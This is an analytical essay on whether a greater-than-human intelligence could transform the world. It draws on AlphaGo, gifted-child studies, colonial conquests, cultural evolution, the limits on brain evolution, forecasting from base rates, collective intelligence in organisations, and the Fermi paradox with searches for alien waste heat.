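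His main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself for three days. Without studying any human games, it surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over thousands of years, which no human could have rediscovered alone. So a different kind of mind can reinvent a body of culture that is too large for any person to reinvent. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are complete and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world. Learning to detoxify manioc by simulated trial and error would require a very good model of the human body.

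Chollet is right that today's achievements depend on accumulated tools, but this does not show that better minds would gain little from them. A superhuman brain in 2017 would have had the same libraries and laboratories as everyone else. The dispute is over how much more it could have done with them.

### Exceptional people

Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and take over the world. Long-term studies of very able children suggest that high intelligence helps people succeed but doesn't guarantee exceptional achievement. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs. As adults they published and patented far more than average, and many entered the professions. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whom Terman had tested and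 turned away, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did.

Nobel Prizes are too rare for that story to be good evidence that IQ hardly matters, though people often cite it as such. Roughly one American in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science, so even if Terman's children had been a hundred times as likely to win one, the group would probably have produced no winners.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in 1971, used harder tests that could distinguish between very able children. Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 people who had scored at the level of the top one in 10,000 before age 13. By age 38, about 44% of them had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans. Even within the top 1%, children who scored in the highest quarter went on to earn patents and publish scientific papers several times as often as those in the lowest quarter.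 The pattern held among people with the same level of degree, so getting into graduate school does not fully explain it.

Greater ability is therefore associated with greater success even at the highest levels that tests can measure, which counts against the idea that its benefits stop just above the average. But ability may not be the only cause. Able children may also have had more ambition, richer parents or better teachers, and the study itself helped some of them get access to advanced courses. Most had successful careers as professors, doctors, lawyers, engineers or executives, which falls far short of transforming the world.

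These people also have brains much like everyone else's. None has a brain ten times the normal size or neurons that fire a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason for this narrow range. If a new mental ability needed ten genes working together, and half the population carried each one, only about one person in 1,000 would inherit all ten. Their children would mostly lose the combination, so evolution could hardly build up complex abilities that only a few people have. Human differences must therefore come mostly from small variations on a shared design. Comparing people can't show how a far greater intelligence would perform, just as a study of people between 1.5 and 2 metres tall might find that height helps in basketball but couldn't show how a player five metres tall would do.

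### What the conquests show

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a popular example of a small advantage turning into domination. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa.

Neither Cortés's force nor Pizarro's conquered an empire by itself. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, especially from Tlaxcala, fought beside the Spanish and greatly outnumbered them. Smallpox had struck the city the previous autumn and killed much of its population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war over the Inca succession. That war had followed the death of the previous emperor, possibly in an epidemic that spread ahead of the Europeans. Pizarro also found allies among peoples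 the Incas had conquered.

Disease was luck for the Spaniards, and it would have helped foolish invaders just as much. Alliances are harder to classify, because finding a rival's enemies and winning them over takes skill. But the Tlaxcalans had their own plan, and they used the Spanish against an old enemy as much as the Spanish used them.

The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean had no comparable help from disease. In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca, one of the richest ports in Asia, with under 20 ships and little more than a thousand men. Better ships and guns, experience of war at sea and some support from merchants in the city were enough. But the Portuguese held ports rather than the interiors behind them, and their attack on Aden two years later failed. Rivals can also end a lead in knowledge by copying it. In southern Chile, the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback and kept the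 Spanish out of most of their territory for more than two centuries.

Cortés and Pizarro had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, so their conquests don't measure the value of a better one. The conquests do show that a small group can gain control of a very large society if it knows things its opponents don't and those opponents are divided. They are weaker evidence for transformation beyond human precedent, because the conquerors seized wealth that others had created, and the world economy did not start doubling every few years as a result.

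### Machines as members of a culture

If Henrich is right that human power comes mainly from sharing and accumulating knowledge, machines might be in an even stronger position, because people share knowledge badly. Experts can pass on what they know only through speech, writing and demonstration, and much of it dies with them. A program can copy a skill exactly to every computer available to run it.

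Yudkowsky argues that humanity also loses research capacity because most people are not scientists, scientists spend only part of their time on their main problem, and thousands of them must each learn the same background. Large groups also combine their thinking poorly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, although they discussed their moves online and had advice from strong young players. Yudkowsky suggests that if communication is the key to human success, people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold at which it begins to work.

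In Henrich's formula, the loss α is zero for exact copies, so even a group of machines as small and isolated as Tasmania's population would keep every tool. But exact copies do not vary either, so β is also zero and the formula gives no improvement. Human copying errors occasionally produce a better net or canoe. Machines would have to create that variety deliberately, by trying different methods or training in different ways, because even a million identical copies might all overlook the same thing. They would also have to recognise which results were better.

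Adding learners has diminishing returns in this model, because the improvement per generation depends on the logarithm of N. With β unchanged, going from a thousand learners to a million adds as much to that improvement as going from one to a thousand. However, machine generations could be much shorter than human ones, and the model describes imitation with lucky accidents, leaving out organised research in which different people work on different parts of a problem.

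Yudkowsky also presents the best objection to his own view, which is that going from no sharing to a little may have brought most of the gain, so perfect sharing would add much less. He replies that the printing press improved communication among people who already had speech and writing, and the gains that followed it seem to have been larger than those that followed either. But the Industrial Revolution came about three centuries after printing reached Europe, so the press can explain only part of those gains.

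The cultural account therefore weakens the case for a lone genius and strengthens the case for a large society of machines that learn from one another. Such a society would still depend on what it could find out about the world, because exact copying would spread a wrong belief about manioc as faithfully as a right one. If the only test were to eat the root and wait, adding more machines would not shorten the wait. Chemistry made a faster test possible. Once people understood that the poison was cyanide, they could measure it in a sample of flour within a day instead of waiting for someone to fall ill.

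## What follows from the absence of greater minds on Earth

No greater-than-human mind appears in recorded history. Some writers take this absence as a reason to doubt that such a mind would change much. Others think it explains why so much remains undone.

### A record that stops at human ability

Everything that people have achieved was within human ability, so their achievements do not show whether something they have never done is impossible or only too hard for them. Similarly, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms gives the same reading for everyone heavier than that.

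For well over a thousand years, alchemists tried to make gold from cheaper metals, and geometers tried to draw a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Both failed. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the geometers' task is impossible. In 1980 researchers at Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn bismuth into gold, in amounts far too small to see. Someone in 1800 who knew only the long record of failure could not have told which task was impossible.

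How strongly people's failure to achieve a feat suggests that it is impossible depends on how likely they were to succeed if it was possible. Suppose someone gives a feat a 50% chance of being possible. If people would have had a 90% chance of achieving it by now, had it been possible, their failure lowers that probability to 9%. If they would have had only a 10% chance, it falls to 47%. If the feat needs a greater mind than ours, people never had a chance, so their failure leaves the probability at 50%.

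A long failure to solve a problem can also mean that people needed more time. Mathematicians tried for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had already drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which specialists are still checking. If his proof is correct, people were able to solve the problem without AI.

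Because Earth has had no greater minds, humans' failure to do something is not evidence that a greater mind couldn't do it, but it is not evidence that one could either. Nobody has built a perpetual-motion machine, for example, and a greater mind would not build one. Evidence that something is possible has to come from physical law or from an example in nature, such as birds, which showed that heavy bodies can fly. Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of the wider argument, accepts this reasoning for intelligence itself in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He says that before engines existed, people might have thought that nothing on land could outrun a cheetah, but matter can also be arranged into a motorcycle, which is faster. He sees no reason to think that humans are near the limit of intelligence, but he adds that the limit could be twice our level or sixty thousand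 times it, and that nobody knows how to find out.

### Just clever enough

Humans may be close to the lowest level of intelligence at which a species can build a technological civilisation. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called us probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", because we got there first. If intelligence rises slowly over the generations, and civilisation follows quickly once a species is clever enough, the species that starts one has no time to become much cleverer first. Technically Exists, a blog, estimated in 2018 that the change from chimpanzee brains to human brains took about 5 million years, and that farming began about 12,000 years ago. At the same average pace, human brains would have changed since farming began by only about a quarter of 1% of the difference between chimpanzee and human brains.

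The dates also cause trouble for this argument. The earliest known members of our species, 300,000 years ago, already had brains close to ours in size. If they were clever enough to start a civilisation, they took a very long time to do it. Farming then began separately in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, so a steadier climate or a larger stock of inherited skills may have set the date. Humans could therefore be some way above the minimum. And since brain growth had stopped long before the first farms, civilisation did not interrupt a steady climb. (Size is an imperfect guide, since it accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in mental ability between people, and brains may have gone on improving in other ways.)

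This long plateau suggests that greater intelligence would have evolved if it had helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) use the same reasoning to test any proposed improvement to the human body, by asking why we have not already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of answer, all of which apply to intelligence: conditions have changed since our ancestors' time, evolution was selecting for something other than what we want, or it lacked the right materials to produce the trait.

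The brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy but 60% of a newborn's. An adult brain twice the size would need about 20 watts more, or some 400 kilocalories a day. A large bar of chocolate provides more than that today, but a forager who needed the extra energy in a hungry season could have died without it.

A useful invention may also leave its inventor with no more surviving children than anyone else. A person who thinks of a better fish-hook has to feed a larger brain, while the neighbours can copy the hook without one. Brains could therefore have stopped growing well before larger ones stopped being useful to the group. Evolved brains are also made of neurons, which have physical limits. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a larger brain has longer connections, which delay its signals, while smaller neurons are more likely to fire by accident.

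The best-known drawback of a large brain is difficult birth through a pelvis suited to walking upright. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) compared newborns' heads with their mothers' birth canals across about 30 primate species. Earlier studies had applied measurements designed for humans to every species, which made other primates' births look easier than they are. With measurements suited to each species, humans still had the tightest fit of any ape. But a primate can evidently evolve a worse fit than ours, since a newborn squirrel monkey's head is larger than the opening it must pass through, and 16% of infants in one captive colony were stillborn.

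Both wider and narrower pelvises still have drawbacks. *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis* cites a large British study that linked wider birth canals to slower walking and more arthritis of the hip, and narrower ones to more obstructed labour. But the pelvis limits only the size of the newborn's head, and most human brain growth comes after birth. According to *Take it to the limit*, a newborn human's brain is 28% of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43% in other primates. Researchers still disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply is the reason. Either way, growth outside the womb avoids part of the problem, though it requires a long and helpless childhood. Childbirth alone therefore cannot explain why adult brains stopped evolving to be larger when they did.

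Other tradeoffs might apply to any mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?* reports an argument by the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig that mental improvements usually bring new problems. Drugs that sharpen attention help people who have trouble concentrating but can make others perform worse, and people with extremely vivid memories may be unable to put a bad experience behind them. Hills concludes that there will probably never be a "supermind". A machine would also have to choose what to attend to. But while a driver must divide attention between the road and the signs, a system of many minds could assign a different mind to each. Computers also aren't limited by the size of a mother's pelvis or by how much food they can gather. The plateau in brain size is therefore good evidence of the burdens that large brains placed on our ancestors,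 but not of how far intelligence can go.

### Estimating from no cases

A forecaster would normally start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. For greater-than-human minds there are no cases. A standard rule for estimating a probability from a small number of cases is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

where n is the number of cases and k is the number in which the event happened. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If ten greater minds had appeared and none had transformed the world, the estimate would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. With no cases it is 1 in 2, and that half comes entirely from the starting assumption. Someone who began at 5% or at 95% should stay there too.

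The absence of greater minds during 300,000 years of human history is evidence about how often such minds appear. The question is what one would do if it existed, so those years should not be counted as 300,000 failures to transform the world.

There are no direct cases, so people reason from a reference class, a set of events they consider similar. The choice of class largely determines the answer. In the table below, the figures for technologies and clever animals are invented to illustrate this.

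| Reference class | Cases | Cases that transformed the world | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than-human minds | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Major technologies | 1,000 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Animals that were the cleverest of their time | 10 | 1 | 17% |
| The arrival of humans | 1 | 1 | 67% |

Greater minds would differ from every technology so far, including electricity, because they would not leave most of the inventing to people. This difference weakens the argument that they would have a small effect on growth because they are one more technology.

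The table omits past changes of growth mode because the rule cannot use them. An event belongs to that class only if growth sped up, so every case is a success. These cases can suggest how large another jump might be, but not how likely greater minds would be to cause one.

Vinge chose the arrival of humans as his comparison, and admitted that he had only analogies to offer. A single case is thin evidence, and this one is also subject to a selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that observers will always find that intelligent life evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was. Similarly, a species whose intelligence had never changed its world much would not be writing about the effects of intelligence.

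If we count other clever animals as well as humans, the record of intelligence leading to dominance looks much worse. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the objection that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously come to dominate them. One can reply that humans crossed a threshold, perhaps the ability to accumulate culture, and that greater minds would start above it. That may well be right, but counting species can't establish it, because it is a claim about causes.

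In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson preferred to reason from past jumps in growth. Yudkowsky replied that such statistics work well when the next case has the same causes as the earlier ones, as when a student predicts how late an essay will be from how late the others were. For an event with new causes, he thought it better to reason about the causes themselves and accept a vague forecast. A persuasive story about causes can be wrong, though, and this method has no past cases to expose the error.

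Cegłowski worries about this, and suggests looking at the people who make the argument. If strangers in robes come to the door with a seemingly perfect proof that a UFO is on its way, their robes are still a reason for doubt. This is sensible advice about one's own credulity, but people with strange habits are sometimes right, and their habits have no bearing on what a greater mind could do.

His talk also gives a better example of how to reason about something that has never happened. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They had no base rate, but they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. No theory of comparable quality links a mind's intelligence to its effect on the world.

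### Predicting the winner

Vinge thought that lesser minds could not foresee what greater ones would do, however much evidence they had. Early in his science-fiction career, he proposed a story about a human with artificially heightened intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." In 1993 Vinge wrote that more and more writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what technology would bring.

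*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, uses chess to show that the limit on predicting a smarter mind is narrower than it sounds. Anyone able to predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have played as well as it did by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have known its moves in advance, but they could still expect it to play well and try to win.

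The article adds an imaginary opponent to make the difference exact. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an onlooker, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The onlooker's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet he should bet on Deep Blue to win and on RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, he should think that he has probably missed something, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

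Prediction is easier in chess because everyone knows the players want to win, but nobody knows what a greater mind would want. According to the article, some things are useful for almost any purpose, so a person who found an alien machine could recognise its pipes and power cables as good design without knowing what the machine was for. By this reasoning, a greater mind with large aims would probably gather energy and materials, while one with modest aims might leave the world largely unchanged.

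A better player also needs a winnable position. Nobody can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, because people already know the best play, and no chess program can force checkmate with only a king. A greater mind would be limited in the same way if the physical world has less room for improvement than people hope.

Cegłowski gives examples of the cleverer side losing: Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, and in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to clear emus from farmland. But bounties worked better against the emus, and hunters claimed about 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of the arrival of Polynesian settlers, who had neither guns nor metal tools. Someone who knew only that people were much cleverer than large birds could not have predicted the machine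 guns or the bounties, and might have been wrong about the first battle, but would have been right to expect people to win in the long run.

So Vinge's wall does not prevent all prediction. Where it does, it rules out everyone's forecasts, including Vinge's own forecast of a transformed world.

### Firms, states and markets

Greater minds are only partly absent from history, since organisations can already do things that no individual can. They do not qualify as greater-than-human intelligence, because such a mind would have to outperform human organisations too. But their record is the closest thing to a test of whether greater intelligence could transform the world.

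AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gathers experiments that compare groups with individuals, and groups usually do better. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than people working alone. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong. Someone other than the proposer usually rejected them, so people are evidently better at catching one another's mistakes than their own.

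Groups can also average their guesses. If people's errors are independent, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of 100 guesses is typically off by about a tenth as much as a single guess. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares. Adding members does not always help either. In a 1952 study of the game Twenty Questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

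*Kasparov versus the World*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen, gives a more hopeful account of the 1999 game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on each move. The crowd held out for 62 moves, and Kasparov often could not tell who was winning. Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old champion who collected ideas from the public forum and from stronger players into a shared tree of moves and replies. An earlier crowd without such coordination had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov. Some of Nielsen's readers objected that a few strong players, with a day to think about each move, did nearly all the work. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. If those readers are right, the game is better evidence for the value of time and organisation than of having many players.

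Organisations do best at work that can be divided into pieces one person can handle. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, a video by Robert Miles, similarly argues that a company that had to win a strategy game would hire the best player it could find and then play about as well as that person.

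The history of states gives some support to the idea that better collective thinking can have large effects. In 1945 the two halves of Korea shared a language and much of their culture. Under different institutions, income per person in the South has grown to more than twenty times that in the North. Sanctions have also held the North back, but organising similar people differently still made a very large difference. The change is not beyond human precedent, because much of the South's gain came from catching up with richer countries.

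*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues against worrying about an intelligence explosion by pointing to existing organisations. It counts a firm's computers as part of the firm, and holds that such organisations already have goals and great power to pursue them. Large companies have existed for more than four centuries, and many have run laboratories to improve their own products and methods for over a century, yet growth in American income per person has stayed at its old pace.

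One reply is that organisations think rather badly. *The UFAI among us* observes that companies pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly, so what junior staff notice may never reach the people who make decisions. An unsigned comment under the AI Impacts article adds that outsiders can often see a company's mistakes for years, and that its share price may jump when it finally dismisses its chief executive. By contrast, even a grandmaster can rarely find a mistake in a modern chess program's play.

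A more basic reason firms have not set off explosive growth is that they are made of people. A company can double its staff only by hiring people who would otherwise work or study elsewhere, and the world's population grows by less than 1% a year. Better management can make those people more productive, but it cannot copy the best of them or make them think ten times faster. So even if adding minds brought very high returns, one would not expect the world's companies to double their combined thinking every year or two.

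## What follows from the absence of visible alien civilisations

Earth has never had a greater-than-human mind, but the galaxy has had some ten billion years and hundreds of billions of stars in which to produce one. If such minds can remake planets and stars, we might be able to see some of their work from Earth. Yet astronomers can explain nearly everything they see without invoking life.

### From Fermi's question to the Great Filter

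The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle at Los Alamos in 1950, when he asked his colleagues where everybody was. Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* points out that he only asked the question. Twenty-five years later, the astronomer Michael Hart introduced the argument that the aliens do not exist.

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with what he called Fact A, that there are no beings from space on Earth now. He calculated that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in hydrogen fuel to speed up and slow down again, which he thought modest. If every new colony immediately sent out its own ships, the frontier of settlement would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, and long pauses between voyages would only double that. Other civilisations have therefore had time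 to reach Earth unless they all set out within the last 2 million years, or the last 1/5,000 of the galaxy's age.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler proposed sending machines instead of settlers. His self-replicating probe, an idea he took from the mathematician John von Neumann, would land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local material and send them on. In a passage that Centauri Dreams (2026) quotes, Tipler argued that this removes the objection about cost, because the original civilisation pays for only the first few probes. He allowed 300 million years for the probes to fill the galaxy, about 3% of its age. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that a sensible civilisation would never release machines that might multiply without limit.

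Hart had already answered objections of that kind by arguing that a reason for staying at home explains Fact A only if it holds for every civilisation at every time. If 10,000 civilisations had arisen, each with a 1% chance of spreading, about 100 would have spread. For even a 50% chance that none did, each would need about a 99.993% chance of staying at home.

Hanson (1998) coined the title phrase of *The Great Filter* for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly. He listed nine stages, from a suitable star through self-copying molecules, cells, sex and large-brained animals to present-day humanity and then colonisation. At least one step must be very unlikely, because none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced a visible expansion. He suggested there might be eleven difficult steps. If one case in 100 got past each step,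 only one star in ten billion trillion would get past them all.

The implications depend on where the filter lies, that is, which step between lifeless matter and a visible civilisation almost always fails. If life hardly ever begins, the absence of visible civilisations is no evidence about what intelligence can do. If civilisations like ours are common but something stops them from spreading, that obstacle might also limit greater-than-human intelligence.

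Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled, but this is weak evidence that life begins easily. Hanson used an example about locks to explain why. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the three hardest take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. He will almost always fail. But in the rare cases where he succeeds, each of those three locks takes only 12 to 14 minutes on average, since a long delay at any of them would have used up the hour. Similarly, any planet with people on it must have completed its hard steps in time, however unlikely they were.

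### Why expansion looks feasible

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) argues that a civilisation able to reach other stars could also reach other galaxies. It assumes that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task, then calculates the energy and time required.

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins by taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. The builders start with one square kilometre of panels. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power throws material off the planet. Half of the material becomes collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On these figures, each square kilometre of collectors can supply material for several hundred more in five years, so about six rounds of growth use up the planet. In their simulation, dismantling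 Mercury took 31 years.

That schedule is too fast because it would generate too much heat. The builders would remove most of the planet in the last four years. If the nine-tenths of the power that does not lift material ended as heat on Mercury, the surface would have to become hotter than the Sun's to radiate it away. The builders could instead do most of the processing in orbit, or dismantle the planet over a few hundred thousand years, which is still short compared with the age of the galaxy.

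The swarm then powers electromagnetic launchers, which fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The table shows what it would take to send at least two probes to every galaxy within reach, using the swarm's entire output.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time to power every launch |
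|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The machine's 30-gram mass is a guess, which Armstrong and Sandberg support by noting that a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree. But an acorn has soil, water and air, and a machine on an asteroid would have none of these. They also tried a 500-tonne machine, based on a much more cautious design from 1980. The longest launch time then rose from six hours to 11,400 years, which would still make little difference over billions of years.

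In "Eternity in Six Hours", Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable part of their plan for reaching other galaxies. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with about the energy of a grenade, so their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy at that speed. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large dust grains as they assumed, probes would have trouble getting beyond our local group of galaxies.

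Running the same calculation backwards gives the number of galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. Probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies, and those that set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have come from 388 million. A single early civilisation in any of these galaxies might have been enough to change what we see.

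Armstrong and Sandberg's plan does not require greater-than-human intelligence. They thought humanity could develop the necessary machines over the next few thousand years. If so, the absence of visible alien civilisations would be puzzling even if no mind could surpass ours, and any explanation must also account for civilisations with only human-level ability.

### Searches for waste heat

A civilisation that uses starlight must release the energy as heat. Equipment at ordinary temperatures gives off this heat as mid-infrared light, so astronomers can look for it without knowing the aliens' motives or waiting for a signal. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) describes how the G-HAT project (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) does this with WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. The project looks for stars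 and galaxies that are unusually bright in the mid-infrared.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 galaxies. None contained a civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight, and only a few could contain one using more than half. Smaller shares are hard to rule out because dust warmed by young stars glows in the same way as a civilisation's waste heat, so the search would have missed a civilisation that had enclosed one star in ten.

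Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched for starlight collectors around individual stars. They compared the visible and infrared brightness of about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years, and removed those whose infrared light had an obvious natural explanation, such as dust around a young star. Seven candidates remained, all of them small, cool stars known as M dwarfs. Unexplained infrared light made up 7% to 17% of their output.

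WISE's images are blurred, however, so heat from a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like heat from the star itself. In 2025, radio observations showed that a source near candidate G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then reported strong signs of background objects for candidates B and C, suggestive signs for A and marginal signs for E and F.

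In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. Beside each star they found a galaxy that accounted for the extra infrared light, and they found no sign of excess heat from the stars themselves. F is now the only one of the seven with no evidence, even suggestive, of a background source. But D had also passed Ren and colleagues' checks, so the lack of such evidence for F means little. The same is true of three newer candidates, for which sharper images are still needed.

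In their 2024 search, Suazo and colleagues underestimated such coincidences because of a selection effect. They calculated how many of the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths would have a galaxy behind them by chance. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Zackrisson and colleagues calculate that there would be about 60 such alignments among the full 5 million stars, although other checks would have removed many of them.

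None of these searches could detect a change on the scale of a planet. Humanity uses about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. A civilisation spread through its planetary system and using a billion times as much energy would still intercept only about 0.005% of its star's light, far below the 7% for the faintest Hephaistos candidates. A transformation far beyond human precedent could have happened around many of these stars without anyone on Earth noticing.

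### How much silence should change the odds

Suppose someone gives even odds that greater minds expand visibly. Let L be the number of earlier civilisations that one would expect to see if they do. It counts only those that developed greater minds early enough, and near enough, for us to see the results. If civilisations arise independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−L), where e is about 2.718. If greater minds do not expand visibly, silence is certain. After seeing an empty sky, the probability that they do expand visibly is therefore

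e^(−L) ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

| L, expected number in view | Chance of silence if greater minds expand | Probability that they expand, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The absence of visible alien civilisations is very weak evidence against the view that greater minds expand if L is 0.1, and very strong evidence against it if L is 10. The conclusion also depends on how likely the view seemed beforehand. Someone who was 90% sure of it would still think it 31% likely if L is 3.

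Estimates of L usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life begins, and by how long a civilisation lasts. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that using a single best guess for each term gives misleading answers.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star is the product of nine unknown fractions, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting each fraction to its best guess of 0.1 gives a product of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none is less than one in 10⁴³. But drawing each fraction at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time, because a few low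 draws are enough to make the product tiny.

The origin of life is the most uncertain term in the Drake equation, because nobody knows how a chemical mixture first became a living cell or how often that happens. Sandberg and colleagues gave this term a range with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their results averaged 27 million detectable civilisations per galaxy, yet implied a 52% chance that we are alone in ours and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The average is high only because of a minority of very optimistic cases.

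Their results let us redo the calculation without choosing a single L. In their model, taking into account that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy raised the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 85%. Being alone guarantees silence, so by Bayes' rule the model's probability of silence was 38 ÷ 85, or about 45%. Someone who began at even odds that greater minds expand should then end at about 31%. This reduction is much smaller than the average of 27 million civilisations would suggest.

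Sandberg and colleagues conclude that silence mainly shows that life is rare, and provides very little evidence about whether civilisations survive or can travel between stars. This conclusion depends on how little we know about life's origin. They say it could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that had begun independently would narrow it a lot. It would also raise L, and silence would become stronger evidence against visible expansion.

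### Why early observers see an empty sky

Silence may also be weak evidence because of where new civilisations can appear. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides aliens into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which fail to do at least one of these. It calls the loud ones in its model "grabby". A planet that grabby aliens have taken will not produce a new civilisation, so any new civilisation must appear in a region they have not reached.

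The speed of expansion determines how much warning anyone gets. If a civilisation a billion light-years away expanded at 99% of the speed of light, its frontier would arrive only about 10 million years after the first light from it (ignoring the expansion of the universe). At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years. So if expansion is very fast, there is only a brief period in which a civilisation like ours can see the aliens coming. L should then count only civilisations whose light has arrived but whose frontier has not, and that number could be small even if grabby aliens are fairly common. (Philosophers disagree about whether our being here at all is further evidence against fast expansion.)

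Under the model, humanity's early appearance is also evidence that loud aliens exist. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most of the time in which life could evolve may lie ahead. If intelligent life needs n hard steps, the chance of completing them within a given time grows roughly as that time to the power n. With six steps, and planets that stay habitable for ten times as long as Earth has so far, only about one civilisation in a million would appear as early as ours. Grabby aliens would explain our early appearance, because they fill the universe and prevent later civilisations from evolving.

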